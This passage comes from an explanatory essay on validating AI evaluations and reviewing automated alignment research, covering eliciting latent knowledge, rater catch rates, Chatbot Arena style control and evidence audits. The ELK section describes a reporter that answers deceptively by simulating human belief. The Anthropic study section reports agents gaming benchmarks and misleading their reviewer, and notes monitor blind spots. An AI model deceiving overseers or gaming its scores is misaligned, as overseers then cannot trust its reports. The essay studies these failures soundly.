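(0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%

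The reviewer's estimate is too low by a factor of about 40, though no paper contains an error. Ten more papers based on the same theory would lower the reviewer's estimate to about 0.0002% and leave the correct one at 2.4%. Only evidence that doesn't depend on the theory, or a test of the theory itself, would help much.

A reviewer who knew about the shared theory could do this calculation. In practice, reviewers would have to find the dependencies, and some could be much less obvious than a theory that all the papers cite. Developers could ask an agent to select a few key papers, leaving fewer connections to trace, but they would then rely on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues note that engineers who write safety cases already map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and that those methods may help here.

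### The diamond in the vault

Developers would save a lot of trouble if they could ask an agent what it knows about the next system and get an honest answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use the example of an imaginary vault to explain why people's verdicts may not be enough to train a model to answer honestly.

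In a thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. A part of the system called the predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and say whether the result is good, and the system carries out plans whose videos they would like. Some of those plans might keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a picture of a diamond.

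To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a reporter, which has access to those calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train the reporter on simple situations where people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is still in the vault.

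| What happens | What the camera shows | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Training penalises the reporter whenever its answer differs from a person's. In the top two rows, both reporters agree with the person, so both get a perfect score. More verdicts on examples like these wouldn't distinguish them. If the bottom row were in the training data with the person's mistaken answer, training would reward the human simulator and penalise the direct translator.

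As in Goodman's puzzle, two rules here fit every examined case. But there is a reason to expect the human simulator, unlike "grue" emeralds, because it copies the process that produced the training answers.

Christiano and colleagues tried to find a training method that would always produce the direct translator. For each method they looked for a conceivable case in which it would fail:

- A trusted person could tamper with the camera and then supply the correct answer, which someone who only watched the video would get wrong. But a reporter might simulate the best conclusion a person could reach after checking every possibility. It would match all these answers and still miss tampering that relied on physics no person understands.
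- AI assistants could teach people more, so that they could label harder cases. But a predictor may learn from data far more cheaply than any assistant can explain the same knowledge to people.
- Training could favour simpler reporters, since translating one concept seems simpler than simulating a person's whole way of thinking. But if the predictor represented the vault atom by atom, the rule for finding the diamond might be the more complicated of the two.
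- People could compare the reporter's answers across similar situations, and become suspicious if it reported tampering only where a person could see it. But a reporter might learn to keep its stories consistent. Christiano and colleagues admit that this objection is far from watertight.

The Alignment Research Center also invited proposals from others. In one round it judged 30 proposals and paid eight people a total of $70,000. Its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the videos look alike. A bad reporter could still earn the reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video.

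These counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find. They reject a method as soon as they can think of one case that defeats it, because they fear that methods that work on today's systems could suddenly fail on more capable ones. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

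Optimists usually reply that honest answers may be the easiest thing for a model to learn. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a reporter may need less computation to read off the answer than to simulate a person. The weak-to-strong experiments give this some support, though a model may learn people's mistakes more easily than those of the small supervisors. Researchers might also learn to read a model's internal calculations directly instead of relying on its answers.

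Another reply is that people can use weaker systems, whose work they can check piece by piece, to solve the problem for very capable ones. This plan to automate alignment research works only if people can review that research accurately.

An agent trained to do alignment research could fail the way the reporter might. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it can then design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If those tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, the agent can predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss the same kinds.

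### The air-conditioner dispute

In 2022 two alignment researchers, Christiano and John Wentworth, spent weeks arguing about portable air conditioners. Wentworth believed that the top-rated new model on Amazon had a basic flaw that most buyers never noticed. Christiano thought the flaw had a much smaller effect than Wentworth did. Both cared about the answer because it might bear on AI. People who tend to overlook serious flaws may overlook fatal ones in AI systems, but ordinary use and review deserve more trust if people usually notice and fix such flaws.

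The air conditioner had a single hose. Such a unit takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window. Warm air then leaks in from outside to replace the air blown out. A second hose stops the leak by letting the unit use outside air to carry the heat away. Buyers feel the cool air from the unit but don't blame the unit for the warm air that comes in elsewhere.

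Christiano estimated that a single hose made the unit 25–30% less efficient. He cited official efficiency ratings and a comparison by The Wirecutter, a product-review site, and he had a formula for the loss:

share of cooling lost = (outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

The exhaust air carries heat out in proportion to the difference between the exhaust and indoor temperatures. The air that replaces it brings heat in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. At 90°F outside, 80°F inside and 130°F in the exhaust, the loss is 10/50, or 20%.

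Both of Christiano's sources gave the leak little weight. The Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the unit. The official rating based 80% of its score on conditions in which the outside air was just 3°F warmer than the inside air, so a leak would hardly matter.

Wentworth published his test plan and prediction in *Preregistration* (2022). He planned to tape a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner and measure how much cooler his bedroom was than the air outside. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and his best guess was that the difference would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33–43%.

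*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports the outcome:

| Fan setting | Difference with one hose | Difference with two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both predictions were too high, and Wentworth's measurements with the air conditioner off suggested why. The room was still 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, probably because of cool rooms next door or because it warmed up very slowly. Much of the difference he had measured therefore had nothing to do with the air conditioner. He concluded that his main metric had mostly failed to measure what he wanted.

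He then compared the room's temperature in each test with its temperature when the unit was off. On the high setting, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. When Wentworth put the measured temperatures into Christiano's formula, it also predicted a large effect, between 75% and 180%, because the exhaust was much cooler than Christiano had assumed.

Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it in advance. The result also depends on how one corrects for the outdoor temperature, which was lower when he ran the test with the unit off. If we subtract 13.1°F from each difference in the table, the second hose improves cooling by about 60% on the high setting and 28% on the low one. He ran each test only once, so we can't tell from the data which correction is best.

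Some commenters thought Wentworth was defending his original view after the evidence had gone against it. One calculated that the single-hose unit had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is all that most buyers want. If so, the buyers' good ratings were accurate for their intended use. Wentworth answered that a second hose would add at most $20 to a price of $300 to $500, and that buyers would surely pay it if they understood the difference.

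Wentworth picked the example because it suited his argument, and he said beforehand that a success would be only weak evidence about flaws in general. The failed metric is more relevant to safety research. Two careful people agreed in advance on what to measure, and the measurement still missed the effect they were arguing about. They found this out because Wentworth could switch the machine off and measure again. Researchers can run similar controls on existing models, but they can't use them to check whether a safety measure will work on a system that is too dangerous to try.

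### Whether checking research is easier than doing it

The main argument for human review is that people can often judge work they couldn't have done. Leike's essay presents "evaluation is easier than generation" as a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. A proof that takes years to find may take a few days to check. In the Stanford study, reviewers of the finished projects found flaws in experiments they hadn't run. If the principle holds, people can supervise agents that are better researchers than they are. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said this was why AI could speed up alignment research so much.

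Reviewers could also use other agents to look for flaws, since it is usually easier to confirm a flaw that someone has pointed out than to find it. In a debate between two agents, for example, a person might need to judge only the one step that the whole argument depends on.

Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he mentioned that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He claims that academic research is not an exception.

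But even when checking is easier than doing, it can still go wrong too often. The raters in the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues only had to check programs, and they were wrong nearly half the time once the model had been trained with RLHF. Confirming one flaw is also much easier than establishing that a long argument has none, which is what a safety assessment requires. And people often evaluate things by trying them. Leike himself has asked how much easier evaluation is than doing the work when there is no feedback from the real world, for instance if a reviewer isn't allowed to run the code. Reviewers of a safety assessment for an untried system are in a similar position.

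Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods don't remove the difficulty. Breaking a fuzzy question into parts helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but some parts will still be fuzzy. Someone then has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't do this well when the answers are uncertain and correlated, as in the example of the ten papers.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a more limited case for optimism. He distinguishes empirical research, which gets results from experiments, from conceptual research, which depends more on argument. Empirical research is easier for people to evaluate because experiments give stronger feedback. They could therefore automate empirical research first and use what they gain to make progress on conceptual research. Carlsmith thinks the attempt has a real chance of succeeding but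 could fail in many ways.

A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong objected that research on making AI more capable will still have an advantage over safety research. Its results eventually show up in easily measured things, such as revenue, and researchers can try again after a failure. They can assess whether a system is aligned only through human judgement, which may be faulty. If so, automation could speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Carlsmith's order of work would still be sensible, but it might be too slow.

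### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested the empirical part of the plan. The study gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Researchers had already built benchmarks for all ten.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Once another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 had approved the code, the method trained a small open model for about half an hour. Separate software then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated

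share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The software then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if even one shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting the others. It also couldn't use a method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

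The researchers tested extrapolation well. The agents never saw the test questions, and for each failure the researchers hid one whole benchmark from them. On these hidden benchmarks, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' methods also improved the results for almost every failure in audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

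The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. The comparison favored the agents because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably contributed to it. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard it as a direct comparison. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own.

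In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

Software or an AI judge produced all these scores, so people didn't have to decide whether a method looked convincing. People did choose the ten failures and the benchmarks for them, and they had to judge whether a better score would mean better behaviour in use. The study gives some reasons to doubt that it always does. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. When the researchers made the agents look for more novel methods, the new method for sycophancy did at least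 as well as the usual one on the benchmarks, but worse in the Petri audit. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and they say their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

The researchers identified 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) in which an agent broke the rules. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. A few attempts involved more than one of these violations. None of the methods reported in the study came from these 39 attempts.

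The 2.4% figure counts only detected cheating. An AI monitor flagged suspicious attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed them. The same model had done the work in the main experiments, so the agents and their reviewer probably share any blind spot about what counts as cheating. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

Chen and colleagues chose this kind of research partly because researchers can test its methods on benchmarks instead of relying on human opinion, which makes it safer to automate. The study is therefore good evidence for Carlsmith's claim that agents can do useful empirical work. It is much weaker evidence about the work that worries Bowkis and colleagues, such as deciding whether ten improved scores mean that the next system is safe. An agent also has no score to improve if a failure is too new or rare to have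 a benchmark, and a more capable system might fail in such a way.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would test the reviewers directly. One team could have an agent hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team, with help from AI, could try to find them. Researchers could also ask agents to redo finished projects whose correct results are known but too recent to be in the agents' training data. Either experiment could measure how often reviewers approve flawed safety research. But both would rely on errors that somebody had planted or already found, in research that people can check. Reviewers might do worse on an assessment of a more capable system, where nobody knows the correct answers.

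## How to test whether an evaluation is valid

Kane's three inferences (scoring, generalisation and extrapolation) need separate tests, so an evaluator has to start from the claim and choose a method that could prove it wrong.

### Planted errors

An evaluator can measure how often raters miss errors by planting known errors among the items they judge and recording the share that the raters flag, called the catch rate. The evaluator also needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that raters flag, because a rater who flags everything will catch every error.

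In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the scores of an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and marked how far they agreed with each. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by two points or more, and they analysed 26 of these changes. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. They caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the scores that were right to within a point. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point ones.

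An evaluator can use the two rates to estimate how many defects there are in a new batch. Let *p* be the share of items that are defective, *s* the catch rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. Raters will flag a share *s* of the defective items and a share *a* of the sound ones, so the total share they flag is

*f* = *s* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)

and therefore

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If raters with the experts' rates flag 12% of a batch, *p* is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.44 − 0.10), or about 5.9%. About nine of every 12 flags would be false alarms, and the raters would miss more than half of the real defects.

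The estimate is also imprecise. If the 12% comes from 300 items, the true flagging rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 16% because of sampling error alone, so *p* could be anything from zero to about 17%. The catch rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 26 errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* and *a* are close together, since the formula then divides by a number near zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for error in both rates.

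The formula doesn't help when raters have flagged nothing, as with the company's 300 approvals. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and, in one test, flagged nothing. Its few flags were almost no evidence of how many defects there were. If the company's raters catch 44% of defects, the 3/*n* bound on the defect rate rises from 1% to about 2.3%. If they can't detect the defects at all, there is no bound.

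All of this assumes that raters catch real defects as often as planted ones. Dong and colleagues had good reason to exclude planted errors that the experts could not verify from the video, but real videos contain such errors. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. If raters catch only 20% of real defects, the same 12% flag rate means 20% of the items are defective, instead of 5.9%.

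A catch rate can also go out of date. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, raters missed more errors after the model was trained with RLHF. Even careful users of the correction have to assume that some error rates still hold in new conditions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether points from two reviews were similar. The researchers had measured the model's error rates on comparisons that involved AI reviews. They assumed that the rates also held when people had written both reviews, which they call "plausible but untested".

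An evaluator can have experts slowly check a random sample of the batch instead of planting errors in it. Suppose ordinary raters flag 12% of 1,000 answers. Experts check 200 of these and find 9% defective, while the raters had flagged 14% of the same 200. Since the raters flagged 14% of the sample but only 12% of the whole batch, the sample seems slightly worse than the batch, and the simplest correction subtracts those 2 points from the experts' figure to give 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* multiplies this adjustment by a factor that keeps random error small. Poor raters make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Errors that the experts also miss still go uncounted.

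### When two verdicts are reasonable

Checking verdicts against gold labels assumes that each item has one right verdict. But a sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, and a rater may find both readings reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the rating form allows only one verdict in such cases.

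Two comments can each get 50 votes for "toxic" and 50 for "not toxic" for different reasons. Half the raters might be sure the first comment is toxic and half sure it isn't, while all 100 think either answer is defensible for the second and choose at random. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic should treat these comments differently. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the difference from the votes unless the form has an option for every combination of acceptable answers. In this case, a "maybe" option would be enough if the instructions told raters to use it whenever both answers were reasonable.

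One study tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, and asked raters for every answer that could reasonably apply. The usual method, which makes raters pick a single answer, sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 30% worse than the best choice. For toxicity, it ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight, but Mistral Small ranked first when the judges were compared against the fuller answers.

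Low agreement can therefore come from a fault in the criteria rather than in the raters. Training the raters to agree would raise kappa and hide the fault. Asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable reveals it, but someone still has to decide which interpretation of the criteria to use. The method also doesn't help when every rater is confidently wrong about a fact.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

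An evaluator who suspects that raters are responding to a proxy criterion, such as tone, can test this by changing that feature alone. For example, the evaluator can write a confident and a hesitant version of an answer that contains a wrong date, keeping the claims the same, and show each rater one version at random. If raters miss the error more often in the confident version, tone is affecting their judgement of the facts.

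Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came close to this design. The researchers gave several language models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, and in simple or technical language. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The instructions also changed the content, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

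Hosking and colleagues also showed some raters an answer to a different question. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they reported more factual errors in it too, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question. A poor general impression of the answer seems to have lowered their opinion of its other qualities.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with different deliberate flaws, and reported a bias in favour of answers with factual errors. In a 2026 experiment, Friedman and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning before a planted error. Such experiments support causal conclusions, but only about the features the researchers varied. For example, finding that tone doesn't affect raters' verdicts doesn't rule out an effect of headings.

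Nobody can rewrite the answers behind votes that people have already cast, so the operators of Chatbot Arena used statistics instead. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model that turns visitors' votes into a ranking. In simplified form,

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

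with similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. Dividing by the total length makes the measure proportional, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a tiny one (0.02). The calculation estimates γ and the models' strengths together. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, γ is positive, and a wordy model gets less credit for its wins.

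GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. A later version, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to these features.

Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. An answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better, so the adjustment could remove credit for real quality as well as for padding. They hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality. The adjusted ranking is still based on visitors' preferences, so it can't show which model's answers are correct.

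Style control doesn't correct for selective reporting, either. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised the Arena for letting some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes the best result, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, purely by chance.

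### Validating AI judges

Language models increasingly do the rating, and researchers mostly justify this by showing that the models' scores correlate with human scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) points out that this argument works only if the human scores are themselves valid. Measurement theorists call the argument convergent validity, and it normally compares a new measure with one already validated.

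Suppose human raters approve 100 fluent answers, ten of which contain a convincing error. A judge that approves every fluent answer agrees with the raters 100% of the time, while a judge that rejects only the ten wrong answers agrees 90% of the time and looks worse. Something similar happened on a small scale in the EduPanel study. The AI system flagged the mistake about meiosis that all 12 experts had accepted, but this correct objection counted against it when Dong and colleagues compared the system with the experts' average scores.

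Chehbouni and colleagues also found that researchers often give the AI judge a different task from the one people did. Many researchers test AI judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores. Its annotators assessed five summaries together and scored fluency from 1 to 5, following a written definition. In three papers that used SummEval to test AI judges, one judge got no definition of fluency and another got a newly written one. The judges also scored each summary alone or compared two, sometimes on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. When the tasks differ in these ways, even a high correlation between the judge's scores and the annotators' is hard to interpret.

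Some researchers don't report agreement properly. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no agreement statistic corrected for chance. He chose the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may be lower in the field as a whole.

Researchers can avoid circularity by checking an evaluation against an independent standard, such as gold labels, planted errors or later outcomes. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete measures of model quality and found no correlation. Human verdicts can still serve as the standard if researchers have tested them, as Freitag and colleagues partly did for translation by having professionals mark individual errors. But researchers need to retest a judge when the systems it rates improve. For example, the judge for the Remote Labor Index was too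 lenient with newer systems.

### More cases of the same kind

Even accurate verdicts on a few tasks may give a poor estimate of how a system would do on others like them. A generalisability study measures where the uncertainty comes from. In a pilot, several systems do the same tasks, and the same raters score every result. The evaluator then splits the variation in the scores into parts, and uses them to work out how many tasks and raters the main evaluation needs. For comparing systems, the error variance of one system's average score is

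V(task)/*t* + V(rater)/*r* + V(residual)/(*t* × *r*)

where *t* is the number of tasks and *r* the number of raters. V(task) is the interaction between systems and tasks, which is large if one assistant is unusually good at refunds and another at deliveries. V(rater) is the interaction between systems and raters, which is large if raters have different favourites. V(residual) covers everything else. A task that is equally hard for every system lowers all their averages alike, so it doesn't affect the comparison. It does matter for a claim about one system's absolute score, and *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a second formula for that case, with extra terms.

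Suppose a pilot gives V(task) = 0.40, V(rater) = 0.02 and V(residual) = 0.40 (invented values).

| Tasks | Raters | Verdicts per system | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.06 |

Doubling the number of tasks helps twice as much as doubling the number of raters, though both require the same number of verdicts. One rater judging 20 tasks does slightly better than two raters judging the same ten, but with only one rater, the evaluator can't measure how much raters differ.

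Researchers often report a generalisability coefficient, which is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the variance between systems is 0.28, the coefficient for the design with ten tasks and two raters is 0.28 / 0.35, or 0.80. Doubling the number of tasks to 20 raises it to 0.88. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied the method to pupils' essays. With two writing tasks and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, and both rose with more tasks.

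AI judges add sources of variation that people don't have. The same judge may give different scores if someone rewords its prompt or runs it again. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in actual use, so that evaluators can see whether to spend their budget on more items, more versions of the prompt or more repeats.

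A generalisability study can't detect an error that all the raters share. If they all reward fluency, V(rater) will be tiny and fluent systems will reliably score well. The tasks also have to be a fair sample of the kind in question. If every task used a tidy transcript, a coefficient of 0.95 describes only how well the scores generalise to other tidy transcripts.

### Cases of another kind

Extrapolation is harder to test because the cases that matter are missing, but evaluators can imitate the problem by withholding a whole family of tasks. For example, the company could keep back every question about returns until the assistant is finished. That comes closer to what will happen with insurance than keeping back a random tenth of the test questions, most of which will closely resemble questions the developers have already used. Chen and colleagues withheld whole families of tasks from Anthropic's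 automated researchers, hiding one complete benchmark for each failure. The company could also remove the help page on returns and see whether the assistant admits that it doesn't know or invents a policy.

The number of withheld families matters more than the number of questions. Five hundred questions about returns still cover only one new subject, and insurance may differ from the familiar subjects more than returns do.

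Rare cases need deliberate sampling, since a random sample of 300 could miss the recalled product. The company could instead check 100 questions about the recall and 200 others. Suppose the assistant gets all 100 recall questions wrong and four of the others. The raw error rate of 35% would be misleading, because recall questions make up a third of the sample but only 0.5% of the traffic. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.005 × 100% + 0.995 × 2%, or about 2.5%. The company should also report the two rates separately. It can only oversample problems that someone has thought of, so random sampling remains useful for finding others.

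Salaudeen and colleagues use the term *predictive validity* for whether an evaluation predicts later outcomes. The company could record raters' verdicts, send out the answers, and check a month later which customers had to ask again. If customers asked again as often after approved answers as after rejected ones, approval would be a poor guide to whether an answer solves the problem. The Stanford researchers ran a more expensive version of this test when they had people carry out research proposals.

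Outcomes are also an imperfect check on raters' verdicts. A company doesn't normally send answers that its raters reject, so it can learn about bad answers they approved but not about good answers they rejected, unless it sends some harmless rejected answers anyway. Customers won't complain about an answer they don't know was wrong. If customers who use the assistant have fewer problems than those who don't, they may just have had easier questions.

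A randomised trial deals with that last difficulty. The company would randomly assign customers to the assistant or its usual service and compare their outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways such trials can still go wrong. For example, people in the comparison group may use an AI system of their own, or the developer may update the model halfway through. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version and treating each study's result as evidence about that particular set-up. Trials also take time, and they can't be used for a system that is too dangerous to try.

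For a few claims, proof can replace sampling. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone states a theorem in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules, however fluent or authoritative the proof looks. A proof that a sorting program puts every possible list in order covers lists that nobody has tried.

People still have to judge whether the theorem expresses what they want. A program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be sorted, so the theorem must also require the output to contain the original items. The company might be able to prove that its software never pays a refund above a set limit, but nobody knows how to write "gives good advice about insurance" as a theorem.

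### Auditing the links

Most claims about an AI system depend on more than one study, and the argument that joins the studies can be unsound even when each study is sound. Reynolds's audit is a way to check for this. For each study, the evaluator records the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of these changes from one study to the next, the argument needs more evidence at that point.

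Reynolds gives the example of a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. These results don't show that the reviewed drafts are reliable, because the application might fail to find an important case on 20% of requests without inventing anything, and neither study would detect this. Vendors of real legal research tools made a similar mistake when they advertised the tools as free of hallucination because they searched trustworthy databases. Reynolds cites a later test in which two of the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

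An argument can also fail when all five descriptions match. Suppose two systems each write 100 drafts. The one with the better benchmark score makes ten errors, mostly omissions, and reviewers catch six. The other makes 40 errors, mostly invented citations, and reviewers catch 39. Reviewers have caught 45 of 50 errors, or 90%. Someone who applies that average to both systems will expect one error to remain in the first system's drafts and four in the second's. The real numbers are four and one, so a firm relying on the average would buy the wrong system. To discover this, someone has to suspect that the kind of error matters and compare the two systems' catch rates. The audit also includes checking whether the studies share data or use related models, because their mistakes may then be related too.

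In Reynolds's main example, an Ontario law firm wants an assistant to draft memos on two subjects, whether a dismissal clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee should get. Before anyone sees the assistant's work, two lawyers list the authorities each memo needs. The assistant drafts each memo twice, once normally and once with irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Lawyers review the drafts, and other people count the defects before and after review without knowing which version they are reading.

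The firm decided in advance to accept a use only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the final memos are defective, and if none contains a citation that doesn't lead to a source. It rejects a use if it can be 95% confident that the rate is above 3%, or if such a citation remains. Reynolds made up the results to show how the audit works.

| Subject and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on final defect rate | Verdict |
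|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | below 2.35% | Supported |
| Dismissal clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | below 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | above 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | above 8.41% | Defeated |
| Later version of the assistant | none tested | none tested | none | Unresolved |

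Both subjects are employment law, but the same procedure left one defective memo on dismissal clauses and 18 on notice periods. The firm could use the assistant for dismissal clauses with ordinary search results and full review. For the second row it needs more cases, because two defects in 200 are too few to reject the use and too many to accept it under the firm's rule. These verdicts don't depend on the developer's benchmark score. The test covered only one assistant, so the firm can't tell whether a higher score would have meant fewer defects.

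The audit finds gaps in an argument but doesn't fill them, and the firm has to defend its choice of a 3% limit. The audit also depends on whether earlier researchers kept the scores for individual questions, because an average can hide changes in them. If adding irrelevant text raises half the scores on a test by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average stays the same. Reynolds cites an experiment of this kind with 32 model-benchmark pairings, in which the average score typically changed by less than one percentage point while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven. An evaluator who has only the averages can't tell which questions got worse, or whether customers will ask those questions.
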